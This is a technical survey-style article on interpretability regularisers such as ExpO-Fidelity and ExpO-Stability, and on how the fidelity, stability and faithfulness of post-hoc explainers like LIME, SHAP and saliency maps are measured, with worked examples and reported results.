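# Interpretability regularisers and the fidelity of post-hoc explanations

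## Local explanations and how their fidelity is measured

An interpretability regulariser is a term in a machine-learning model's training loss that penalises the model for being hard to explain. Ordinary training minimises a prediction loss, which grows with the model's errors on the training data. The regulariser adds a penalty that grows as some simple description of the model gets worse, scaled by a regularisation weight. The aim is a model that existing explanation tools describe accurately.

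Anyone can read a short decision tree or a linear formula with five terms and see how it reaches its output. Such models are inherently interpretable because their structure supplies the explanation. People call a deep neural network a black box because, although they can inspect all its weights, there are far too many for a person to follow the calculation. The usual response is a post-hoc explanation, which describes the trained model's behaviour without changing the model. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) also separates global explanations, which cover a model's behaviour in general, from local ones, which cover a single prediction.

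Most of the work on regularisers concerns local explanations, because a global explanation can easily be inaccurate. In a model that scores loan applicants, for example, extra income might raise the score steeply for poor applicants and hardly at all for rich ones, so no single number describes the effect of income for both. A single number may describe the effect quite well near one particular applicant, but only there. A feature that matters a lot for this applicant may matter little for the model as a whole, and vice versa.

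### How LIME builds an explanation

An explainer is a procedure that produces post-hoc explanations. The best known is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. "Model-agnostic" here means that LIME only needs to run the model and look at its outputs. To explain one prediction, it goes through these steps:

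1. Rewrite the input as a row of ones, with a one for each piece that a person can recognise. In a text the pieces are words. In an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many variants of the input by switching random subsets of the ones to zeros, which deletes those words or greys out those patches.
3. Run the model on every variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant z a weight that falls with its distance D from the original x, namely π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ decides how local "local" is.
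5. Fit a linear model g to the recorded outputs, counting each variant according to its weight and allowing at most K non-zero coefficients.

With z′ for the row of ones and zeros that belongs to variant z, the fit looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

subject to the limit on K. LIME approximates this by first picking K features with the lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fitting the coefficients of those K by least squares. The coefficients are the explanation. In a table of numbers, such as house prices with their predictors, each coefficient estimates how far the model's output would move if that feature rose by one unit.

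A local explanation can reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant features, which its accuracy alone would not show. In one of the original examples, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

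LIME always returns a linear model, whether or not one fits. If the black box is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model describes it well there, and a better explainer of the same kind would not help. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with ExpO, a regulariser that penalises such nonlinearity during training.

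### MAPLE, SHAP and saliency maps

LIME users define the neighbourhood by choosing a distance and a width. MAPLE, which Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) proposed in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, learns the neighbourhood from data. It trains a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the black box's predictions and weights each training point by how often it lands in the same leaf as the input. The explanation is a linear regression fitted with those weights. The trees tend to split where the black box's output jumps, so the neighbourhood stops at the jump.

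*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the input's features. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in expected output. Averaging these credits over every possible order gives the Shapley values, an idea from game theory, which add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average one. A SHAP value is not a slope. In a linear model with independent features, a feature with weight w has slope w everywhere, but its SHAP value is w times the feature's value minus its mean. A feature with a huge weight therefore gets a SHAP value near zero for an applicant who is about average on that feature. SHAP is still closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns the Shapley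 values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weights with a particular set that favours variants with nearly all features present or nearly all absent.

A gradient saliency map needs access to the model's derivatives. It is a heat map of the size of the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel. These maps are often noisy. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) describes several attempts to reduce the noise. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients accumulates derivatives along a path from an uninformative reference input to the real one. The paper's own method is a regulariser that trains the model to keep its output the same when the pixels with the smallest gradients are removed.

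LIME and MAPLE produce a function g that predicts the black box's output for inputs near the one being explained. A saliency map assigns an importance value to each pixel but doesn't predict an output. Which fidelity scores apply to an explainer therefore depends on whether it predicts outputs.

### Neighbourhood fidelity, point fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. Here f is the model, g is the explanation at an input x, and N_x is the neighbourhood of x, a distribution of inputs close to x. The ExpO paper by Plumb and colleagues uses three scores, and lower is better for all of them.

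**Neighbourhood-fidelity error:** NF = E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²], with x′ drawn from N_x

**Point-fidelity error:** PF = (g(x) − f(x))²

**Stability error:** S = E[‖e(x) − e(x′)‖²], with x′ drawn from N_x

Here E is the average over draws of x′, and e(x) is the explanation at x, written as a list of coefficients. PF is NF with the neighbourhood shrunk to the single point x.

NF measures how well an explanation predicts the output after small changes to the input, while PF measures how well it predicts the output for the unchanged input. S measures how much the explanations of two nearly identical inputs differ, not whether either explanation is right. An explainer that returned the same coefficients for every input would have S = 0, even if those coefficients predicted the output poorly.

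A small example makes the difference between NF and PF concrete. Let the model be f(x) = x², let the input be x = 1, and let the neighbourhood be a normal distribution around 1 with standard deviation σ = 0.5. Write a nearby input as x′ = 1 + δ, so that δ has mean 0 and variance σ². Then

f(x′) = 1 + 2δ + δ².

One candidate explanation is the tangent to f at the input, 2x − 1. At x′ it predicts 1 + 2δ, so its error is δ². At the input δ = 0, so PF = 0. The mean squared error over the neighbourhood is E[δ⁴], which equals 3σ⁴ for a normal distribution, so NF = 3 × 0.0625 = 0.1875.

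Another candidate is the straight line with the lowest NF. To find it, we choose a constant c and a slope correction b that minimise E[(δ² − c − bδ)²]. Since δ is symmetric around zero, δ² and δ are uncorrelated, so b = 0 and the slope stays at 2. The best c is the average of δ², which is σ². The line is therefore 2x − 1 + σ², or 2x − 0.75, which is the tangent raised by 0.25. At the input it predicts 1.25 where the model outputs 1, so PF = σ⁴ = 0.0625. Its mean squared error over the neighbourhood is the variance of δ², which is 2σ⁴, so NF = 0.125.

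A third candidate is the flat line that equals the model's output at x, which here is 1. Plumb and colleagues use it in the MAPLE paper to argue against PF. The line's error at x′ is 2δ + δ², so its NF is 4σ² + 3σ⁴.

| Explanation of x² at x = 1 | PF | NF |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent, 2x − 1 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Best local line, 2x − 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Constant, 1 | 0 | 1.1875 |

The tangent scores better than the best local line on PF but worse on NF. The tangent and the constant both have a PF of zero, although the constant gives no hint that x affects the output. With a steeper function, the constant's NF could be arbitrarily large, while its PF would still be zero.

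Of the two sloping lines, the tangent is closer to the model than the best local line whenever x′ lies within about 0.35 of the input, which covers roughly 52% of the draws. It has the worse NF because its errors further out are larger and NF squares them. At x′ = 2, for instance, the model outputs 4, the tangent predicts 3 and the best local line predicts 3.25. The tangent is still the better choice for someone who cares only about tiny changes.

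The size of the neighbourhood matters just as much. Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the NF of the tangent from 0.1875 to 0.0003 and that of the best line from 0.125 to 0.0002, even though the model and the tangent are unchanged. An NF figure therefore means little unless the neighbourhood is also reported, and figures from studies with different neighbourhoods are not comparable.

S is the same for both sloping lines. Both have slope 2x at any input x, so if we count only the slope, S = E[(2 − 2x′)²] = 4σ² = 1 for each.

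### Infidelity

Saliency maps and SHAP produce a list φ of one number per feature, with no function g to put into NF. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, score such lists by how well they predict changes in the output. Let I be a random perturbation that somebody subtracts from the input. Then

INFD = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where I·φ multiplies each feature's perturbation by its importance number and adds up the results. Lower is better. The score compares the change that φ predicts with the change that actually happens.

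The infidelity of φ equals the NF, over the inputs x − I, of the linear explanation that has slopes φ and passes exactly through the model's output at x. Infidelity therefore ignores any constant that an explainer adds. In the example above, both sloping lines have φ = 2, so with perturbations from the same normal distribution both have an infidelity of 3σ⁴ = 0.1875. The best local line had the better NF because it was raised by a quarter, which doesn't affect its infidelity.

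Infidelity depends heavily on the choice of perturbation. Yeh and colleagues list several options, including moving the input to a fixed baseline such as a black image, moving only some of its features to that baseline, and removing random square patches from a picture. They also proved that several existing explainers are each optimal for some choice. If the perturbations are vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time, the best possible φ is the gradient, which is the basis of a saliency map. With a certain distribution over subsets of features, multiplying the best φ by the input gives the Shapley values. Whether gradients or Shapley values have lower infidelity therefore depends partly on which perturbations a user has in mind.

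The same paper also defines max-sensitivity, which is similar to S but uses the largest change in the explanation within a given radius of the input instead of the average squared change.

### Faithfulness and the removal tests

An explanation is faithful if the features it identifies as important are those that the model's output depends on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that many authors use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms. However, an explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose a model's output is its first feature, f(x) = x₁, and the second feature always equals the first in the neighbourhood. The explanation g(x) = x₂ then reproduces every output there, so NF = 0 and PF = 0. But the model never uses x₂, so changing x₂ alone would not change the model's output.

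Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what a person would have picked out. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, scores the two separately because a model may reach its answer from words that no human annotator would mark. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car in a photograph by the road it is on. A correct explanation would highlight the road, so it would score lower when compared with a human-drawn box around the car.

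Researchers commonly test an explanation's faithfulness by removing features and measuring how the model's output changes. These tests require only a ranking of features by importance, so they work for saliency maps as well as for LIME.

**Deletion and insertion curves.** Petsiuk and colleagues rank an image's pixels by importance and replace them with a constant value, starting with the most important. The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in order of importance, and here a larger area is better. They use a blurred copy because pasting pixels onto a plain canvas creates sharp edges that can mislead a classifier. An oval region, for example, may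 look like a balloon. They don't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Deletion tests whether the output falls when the supposedly important pixels are removed, and insertion tests whether adding those pixels is enough to restore it. Deletion starts by evaluating the model on the real image and stays close to it in the early steps, while insertion starts far from it. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion because of this difference.

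**Comprehensiveness and sufficiency** are the equivalents for a short list of selected words, which DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class.

Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without the rationale)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(the rationale alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 chance of being positive. The probability falls to 0.30 when the rationale is removed and to 0.85 when only the rationale is kept, so comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good scores. Now suppose the review contains two glowing sentences, either of which is enough for the model to predict a positive review, and the rationale includes only one. Sufficiency is still excellent, but comprehensiveness is close to zero because the other sentence keeps the probability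 high. Comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction depends on the selected words, and sufficiency measures whether those words are enough to produce it. For explainers that rank all the words, the benchmark averages each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called **ROAR**, short for "remove and retrain". An image with half its pixels greyed out looks unlike the training data, and a model may fail on it for that reason alone. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. Retraining on images with the same kind of damage brought accuracy back up to 63.53%, which suggests that most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

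ROAR therefore ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, trains new models from scratch on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. A sharp fall in accuracy counts in the explainer's favour. Each result is an average over five training runs, and the comparison includes a random ranking and a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the model. Because of the retraining, the model being tested is not the one the explainer described, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes from this that ROAR indicates which features carry information in the dataset more than which features a particular model uses. That makes it an odd fit for judging a regulariser, which affects only the model trained with it.

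The many tests in use can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Shanklin and colleagues proved this with a toy model of four on/off features whose output is 20 when all four are on. Switching off each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Each explanation's rationale is its two top-ranked features.

| Importance numbers | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
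|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. Infidelity is computed here by switching off one feature at a time, so the explanation that lists the four single-feature drops scores perfectly. But because the features interact, features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so the same explanation ranks last on sufficiency. It also ranks last on comprehensiveness. The rankings differ even though all the calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that asking for faithfulness in general does not specify what an explanation should get right, and that whoever picks a measure must justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

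### Three views of what to do

No explainer is guaranteed to score well on an arbitrary black box, and researchers disagree about the remedy. Supporters of interpretability regularisers would keep the black box and the explainers, but train the model so that the explainers describe it better. Advocates of inherently interpretable models would build the explanation into the model's structure, so that no post-hoc approximation is needed. Sceptics doubt that the scores are the right target, since training may improve a score such as NF without making the explanations more accurate about why the model produced its output.

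## Penalising departures from local linearity during training

An interpretability regulariser can make a deep network easier to explain with little loss of accuracy only if such a solution exists. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) argue in *Beyond Sparsity* that a deep network usually has many solutions of similar accuracy, some of which may be much easier to explain than the one ordinary training reaches.

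In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a toy dataset of five-by-five-pixel images in which either of two rules separates the two classes perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three top-middle pixels all differ in colour, while in the other class neither is true. With ordinary training, a network learned the corner rule after every random restart, but with an extra term in the loss it learned the top-middle rule instead.

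ExpO uses this freedom to find a network that is nearly linear around each input. Earlier penalties used it for other purposes, and each needed either expert knowledge or one particular kind of explanation.

### What earlier penalties required

In Ross and colleagues' method, an expert marks the features of each training example that should not matter. The marks form a matrix A, with a 1 where feature d is irrelevant to example n and a 0 elsewhere. The loss then gains the term

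λ₁ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²,

where the outer sum runs over all examples and features, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k for example n. The derivative measures how strongly a tiny change in that feature would move the log-probabilities. The penalty therefore pushes the model to ignore the marked features and leaves the others alone.

One of their tests, Decoy MNIST, consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% on digits without squares. Training with the penalty overcame this problem.

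The annotation takes work. Getting the model to switch rules on the toy dataset took about a thousand annotated images, or 5% of the data, although 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. When no annotations are available, Ross and colleagues train one model, mark the features where its gradients are largest, train a second model that has to avoid those features, and repeat this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. This produces several models that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert still has to choose among them.

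Researchers still build penalties from expert knowledge, especially in medicine. Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, predict whether patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells, will die within five years of diagnosis. They had records of 812 patients from Helsinki University Hospital and tried two penalties on a neural network:

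- The alignment penalty keeps the network's predictions close to those of a logistic regression with only two features.
- The stage penalty sorts patients into the three stages of an established clinical system and penalises the squared gap between each prediction and the death rate for that patient's stage. In the full dataset those rates were 16%, 55% and 70%.

Both penalties changed which features the network relied on, as measured by SHAP. Without a penalty, the top feature was a blood protein, free lambda light chains, followed by age and the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase (LDH). With the alignment penalty, the top two features at every regularisation weight were age and LDH, the two used in the logistic regression. Rachidi and colleagues call these features "manually chosen" in the abstract, but they found them by trying every pair and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss,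 so this penalty contains less clinical judgement than it seems to. The stage penalty contains more, and it made age much less important at most weights. The staging rule uses age only to set the threshold for a high LDH value. The best regularised network reached an accuracy of 0.721, against 0.689 for the unregularised one, a difference of about four patients in a test set of 122.

These medical penalties and the gradient penalty all specify what a model should rely on, but none of them measures how accurately an explainer describes the finished model. A SHAP ranking that moves towards age and LDH is evidence that the network changed, but SHAP's accuracy may be the same as before.

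Tree regularisation, the method in *Beyond Sparsity*, needs no annotations and measures how easy the model is to explain, but only with a decision tree. It fits a single tree to the predictions of the whole network. The penalty is the tree's average path length, which is the average number of yes-or-no tests applied to an input before it gets a prediction. Building a tree is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot use this number directly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. They keep retraining it as those weights change, and add randomly drawn weights to its training data because there are few real examples early on.

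On a toy problem with a parabola-shaped class boundary, tree regularisation produced networks with good predictions and short trees. L1 and L2 penalties, which penalise the absolute and squared size of the weights, never produced both, whatever their strength. But someone using LIME needs a linear explanation that is accurate around one input, and a short tree for the whole network doesn't guarantee that.

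*Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced ExpO's closest predecessor. It describes training as a cooperative game between the network, called the predictor, and a set of simple models called witnesses, one for each neighbourhood. Training alternates between refitting each witness to the predictor's current outputs in its neighbourhood and updating the predictor's weights to reduce the prediction loss plus its distance from the witnesses. A witness can be a linear model, a decision tree or any other model that is quick to fit.

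Their main test was to predict 12 kinds of toxicity for 7,831 molecules. The predictor is a neural network that takes each molecule as a graph, and the witnesses are decision trees that split on whether a molecule contains certain substructures. They measured agreement by how often a witness and the predictor ranked two molecules in the same order. Training with the game raised this from 0.922 to 0.967, and witness trees up to three levels shallower still scored 0.958.

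Lee and colleagues also compared two trees for the same molecule, one explaining an ordinary network and the other a regularised one. They grew the ordinary network's tree until it matched its network about as closely as the other tree matched the regularised network. The ordinary network's tree was deeper and split off one molecule at a time, and a chemist could learn little from it. This is a good argument for intervening during training, because adding detail to an explanation afterwards may raise its fidelity without making it informative.

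For time series, the neighbourhoods in this work are windows of consecutive time steps. For a molecule, the neighbourhood contains every molecule whose Tanimoto similarity to it (a standard measure of shared substructures) is above 0.6. Plumb and colleagues say that the molecular version requires domain knowledge. Software assembled the neighbourhoods automatically, but somebody first had to choose a suitable similarity measure and cut-off.

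### How ExpO-Fidelity works

ExpO trains a model f on N examples by minimising

(1/N) Σ [L(f, xᵢ, yᵢ) + γ · R(f, Nᵢ)],

where L is the usual prediction loss, R is the interpretability regulariser, Nᵢ is a neighbourhood of xᵢ and γ is the regularisation weight. In ExpO-Fidelity, R estimates the lowest neighbourhood-fidelity error that any linear explanation could reach around xᵢ. For every example in a training batch, the algorithm does the following:

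1. Draw m random inputs from the neighbourhood.
2. Run the current network on each of them.
3. Fit a linear model to the outputs by least squares.
4. Take the mean squared residual of that fit as the penalty R.
5. Multiply R by γ, add the prediction loss, and update the network's weights by gradient descent.

The sampled inputs need no labels, because the line is fitted to the network's own outputs. Training discards each line after the update. LIME is used only after training, since running a full explainer for every example would be slow and might not give usable derivatives.

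Suppose the neighbourhood sample consists of the inputs −1, 0 and 1, and the network outputs 1, 0 and 1. The best line is flat at 2/3. Its residuals are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, so

R = (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) / 3 = 2/9.

If the network computes 10x instead, its outputs are −10, 0 and 10. The line 10x fits them exactly, so R = 0. The penalty would still be zero if the slope were steeper.

Gradient descent updates the weights using the derivative of R with respect to each output. Moving an output also moves the fitted line, but this adds nothing to the derivative, because least squares places the line where small movements of it have no first-order effect on the error. The derivative of R with respect to output j is therefore 2/m times residual j. In the first example the three derivatives are 2/9, −4/9 and 2/9, so a descent step lowers the two outer outputs and raises the middle one, which flattens the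 V. If a step of size 0.5 could move the outputs directly, they would become 8/9, 2/9 and 8/9, and R would fall from 0.22 to 0.10. In practice the step changes the network's weights, and ordinary backpropagation carries the derivatives from the outputs back to them.

The prediction loss works against this flattening if the labels really are 1, 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues worked out the balance for their version of the game, assuming squared errors, a linear witness and a predictor flexible enough to take any value. If the three points share one neighbourhood, the optimal output at each point is

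(label + λ · value of the line) / (1 + λ),

where λ is their regularisation weight. With λ = 1 each output is halfway between its label and the line, which gives 5/6, 1/3 and 5/6. The mean squared prediction error rises from 0 to 1/18, and the penalty falls from 4/18 to 1/18. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the V in the labels is real or just noise.

This calculation carries over to ExpO because the two penalties are very similar. Plumb and colleagues present differentiability as a main difference, which is fair for decision trees. But with linear witnesses and squared errors, the symmetric form of the game has the same penalty as ExpO-Fidelity, except that it uses neighbouring data points instead of random samples. The meta-reviewer at NeurIPS, which published their paper, named lack of novelty as the biggest concern and praised the experiments. Random sampling is still a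 practical advance because it works on any table of numbers without a special definition of which examples are neighbours.

### The intercept and the number of samples

The worked example includes an intercept, but the algorithm as printed fits βᵀx′, which must equal zero when all features are zero. For the outputs 1, 0 and 1, this lowers the fitted line to zero and triples the penalty to 2/3. Omitting the intercept can also penalise a function that is already linear. For 10x + 5, the best line through the origin misses every output by 5, so R = 25.

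The paper's theory also needs an intercept, because it relies on the claim that R never exceeds the variance of the outputs in the neighbourhood. A nonzero constant output has zero variance, but a line through the origin cannot match it for inputs around zero. When implementing ExpO from the pseudocode, adding a feature that always equals 1 solves the problem, because its coefficient acts as the intercept.

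The fit must also have more samples than coefficients. If the only samples were −1 and 1, a line with an intercept would pass through both outputs whatever they were, and R would always be zero. A linear model with p coefficients can match p outputs exactly, so the penalty has no effect with fewer than p + 1 samples. Lee and colleagues prove the corresponding lower bound for their neighbourhoods and show that a decision tree of depth k needs at least 2ᵏ + 1 points.

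ExpO-Fidelity needs a lot of computation for inputs with many features, because the number of samples, m, has to grow at least as fast as the number of features, d. Least squares takes about d²m operations to set up the equations and d³ to solve them, so the total grows at least as fast as d³. That is about 730,000 for one of the test datasets, which has 90 features, and about 480 million for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784. Training repeats the least-squares fit for every example in every batch, and also has to run the network on all m samples for each one.

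ExpO-1D-Fidelity avoids most of this computation. At each update, it picks one feature at random, varies only that feature, and penalises the model's departure from a line in that direction, so the number of samples it needs does not depend on d. Over many updates, it covers every feature.

Penalising nonlinearity along one feature at a time takes less computation but misses interactions between features. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ is exactly linear when only one feature varies, so the one-dimensional penalty is always zero. But when both features vary independently with standard deviation σ, the best linear explanation has a mean squared error of σ⁴, or 0.0625 for σ = 0.5. A network trained with the one-dimensional penalty can therefore keep products of features that LIME's linear explanation cannot represent.

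### A different penalty for images

Plumb and colleagues use neighbourhood fidelity only for what they call semantic features, such as income or the concentration of a chemical, where people understand what a change means. A small change in one pixel usually means nothing to people, so for images they use saliency maps and try to improve the stability error S instead.

Measuring S exactly during training would require computing an explanation for every sampled input. ExpO-Stability uses a simpler penalty, which is the mean squared difference between the network's outputs at the sampled inputs and its output at x:

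R = (1/m) Σ (f(x′ⱼ) − f(x))².

Plumb and colleagues note that Zheng and colleagues had explored a similar procedure in 2016 to make networks robust to adversarial changes. It differs a lot from the fidelity penalty:

| Outputs at −1, 0 and 1 | ExpO-Fidelity | ExpO-Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| −10, 0, 10 | 0 | 200/3 |

The straight line, which had no penalty under ExpO-Fidelity, now has a penalty a hundred times as large as the V's. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Plumb and colleagues wrote that the fidelity term encourages linear behaviour and the stability term uniform behaviour.

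Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO-Stability on MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits, with a convolutional network. Pixel values varied by up to 0.05 in either direction in both training and testing. S fell from 6.94 to 0.0008 while accuracy stayed at 99%, and the saliency maps looked much cleaner, emphasising the presence or absence of certain pen strokes. The NeurIPS version reports the two figures as values of S, while the 2019 workshop version reports them as average unsquared distances.

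S depends on the scale of the explanations, so part of its drop by a factor of more than 8,000 may come from smaller gradients. If training shrank every gradient to a hundredth of its size, the squared version of S would fall by a factor of 10,000, but the saliency maps would look exactly the same after rescaling for display. A penalty on changes in output does shrink gradients. The cleaner maps are evidence that the pattern improved too, but we can't tell from S alone how much each change contributed to the drop.

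### Tangents, slopes and weights

Penalising the model's gradient may be simpler, since it requires no sampling and little compute. The tangent at x, or first-order Taylor approximation, is also a linear explanation. Plumb and colleagues object that a tangent describes only an infinitesimal region and cannot be adjusted to cover a larger one.

The function f(x) = 10x + 0.1 · sin(100x) shows the problem. It is nearly a straight line of slope 10, with a tiny ripple. Its derivative is 10 + 10 · cos(100x), which is 20 at x = 0 and 0 at x ≈ 0.03, so tangents at two almost identical inputs suggest very different effects of x on the output. Over a neighbourhood with standard deviation 0.5, the best line has slope 10 and a mean squared error of about 0.005, while the tangent at zero has an error of about 25.

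Another option is to limit the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope that the function reaches anywhere in the region. This also makes a model smoother, but it penalises the function 10x ten times as heavily as the function x, even though a linear explanation describes both perfectly. ExpO-Fidelity first subtracts the best-fitting line and penalises only the remainder. Plumb and colleagues compare this to controlling the remainder's Lipschitz constant or total variation.

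They also say that an upper bound on any one of these three quantities bounds the other two. The ripple is a counterexample. If its frequency rises from 100 to 10,000 while its height stays at 0.1, the mean squared error of the best line is still about 0.005, but the steepest slope of the remainder rises from 10 to 1,000. Limiting the slope does limit the fidelity error within a neighbourhood of fixed size, but the reverse does not hold. A network trained with ExpO-Fidelity may therefore still have erratic gradients, and a good LIME score does not guarantee a useful gradient saliency map.

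Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties shrink a model's weights without measuring how its outputs change around an input. Those outputs can be curved or straight whether the weights are small or large. Plumb and colleagues trained networks with both penalties on six of their datasets and found little effect on the explanation scores.

### Results with LIME

The main experiments use seven regression datasets, most of them small. The house-price dataset, for example, has 506 rows. The largest, MSD, has 515,345 songs, and the model predicts each song's release year from acoustic features. Plumb and colleagues scaled every feature and target to mean 0 and variance 1, trained 20 networks per setting, and computed LIME explanations on test data, using 1,000 test songs for MSD. The table gives LIME's neighbourhood-fidelity error.

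| Dataset | Ordinary | L2 | L1 | ExpO-1D | ExpO-Fidelity | Reduction with ExpO-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autompgs | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 73% |
| communities | 0.110 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 28% |
| day | 0.0012 | 0.00015 | 0.00018 | 0.0010 | 0.00004 | 97% |
| housing | 0.140 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.064 | 0.057 | 59% |
| music | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 41% |
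| winequality-red | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.0029 | 0.0025 | 92% |
| MSD | 0.117 | – | – | 0.0575 | 0.029 | 75% |

ExpO-Fidelity had the lowest error on every dataset. L1 and L2 lowered the error slightly on some datasets and raised it on others. They made a large relative difference only on "day", where the relationship between inputs and target is almost linear and all the errors are tiny.

The targets have a standard deviation of 1, so the square root of an error gives its typical size in standard deviations. LIME's explanation of an ordinary housing network was off by about 0.37 standard deviations of the house price, and ExpO-Fidelity reduced this to 0.24. That is clearly better, but still a fairly large error for someone using the explanation to predict a price. On the wine data, the typical error fell from 0.18 to 0.05.

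Plumb and colleagues summarise the improvement in fidelity as at least 25%. That is correct for LIME's neighbourhood-fidelity error, where the smallest reduction is 28%, on the "communities" dataset. It isn't quite correct for point-fidelity error, which fell from 0.100 to 0.080 on the same dataset, a reduction of 20%. Stability improved more than either, by 74% to 97%.

The authors also tested a classification problem. SUPPORT2 contains 9,104 hospital patients, and the model predicts which of them die in hospital. LIME explained the two logits, which are the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. Each entry is an average over ten trials:

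| LIME score | Logit | Ordinary | ExpO-1D | ExpO-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF | positive | 0.182 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| NF | negative | 0.205 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| S | positive | 0.0255 | 0.0076 | 0.0047 |
| S | negative | 0.0289 | 0.0073 | 0.0047 |

ExpO-Fidelity reduced the neighbourhood-fidelity error by about three quarters, and the version that needs less computation more than halved it. Prediction accuracy changed by a percentage point or less.

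In all these experiments, neighbourhood and point fidelity are almost the same. On SUPPORT2, for example, the ordinary network's scores for the positive logit were 0.182 and 0.177. So most of LIME's error came from its line being too high or too low at the explained input itself. This suggests that LIME fitted its line over a much wider region than the one used for testing. Such an offset doesn't affect infidelity, which measures only the error in predicted changes. The difference between neighbourhood and point fidelity is a rough guide to that error, and on SUPPORT2 it fell from 0.005 to 0.001 with ExpO-Fidelity. The explanations therefore probably got better at predicting changes as well, but this accounts for only a small part of the reported gain.

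ExpO-Fidelity changed the model itself, making the network close to a single linear formula across five example wines. LIME's coefficient for sulphates ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 with an ordinary network, but only from 0.16 to 0.18 with the regularised one. In the latter case, the coefficient for alcohol was 0.30 for all five wines, and the other coefficients barely varied. One wine's neighbourhood-fidelity error dropped from 0.61 to 0.00007.

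Lee and colleagues point out that strict local linearity implies global linearity, since neighbourhoods overlap and the linear functions must agree where they do. A moderate penalty permits gradual bending, but the network may not need any on data with little curvature. On the wine data, much of the gain in fidelity seems to come from making the network close to an ordinary linear regression.

The regularised model can also rely on different features from the ordinary one. In five housing examples, the coefficient for LSTAT, the share of lower-status residents in the area, was between −0.18 and −0.28 for the ordinary network and between −0.43 and −0.47 for the regularised one. Plumb and colleagues report that the regularised model generally relied more on LSTAT and less on distance to employment centres, access to highways and tax rates. ExpO therefore cannot help someone understand an existing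 model, because the better explanation describes the regularised model instead.

### Why the gains should reach new inputs

ExpO penalises nonlinearity only around training examples, but users want explanations for new examples. The test results above are the most direct evidence that the gains extend to these. Plumb and colleagues also give a theoretical bound, which first appeared in the 2019 version.

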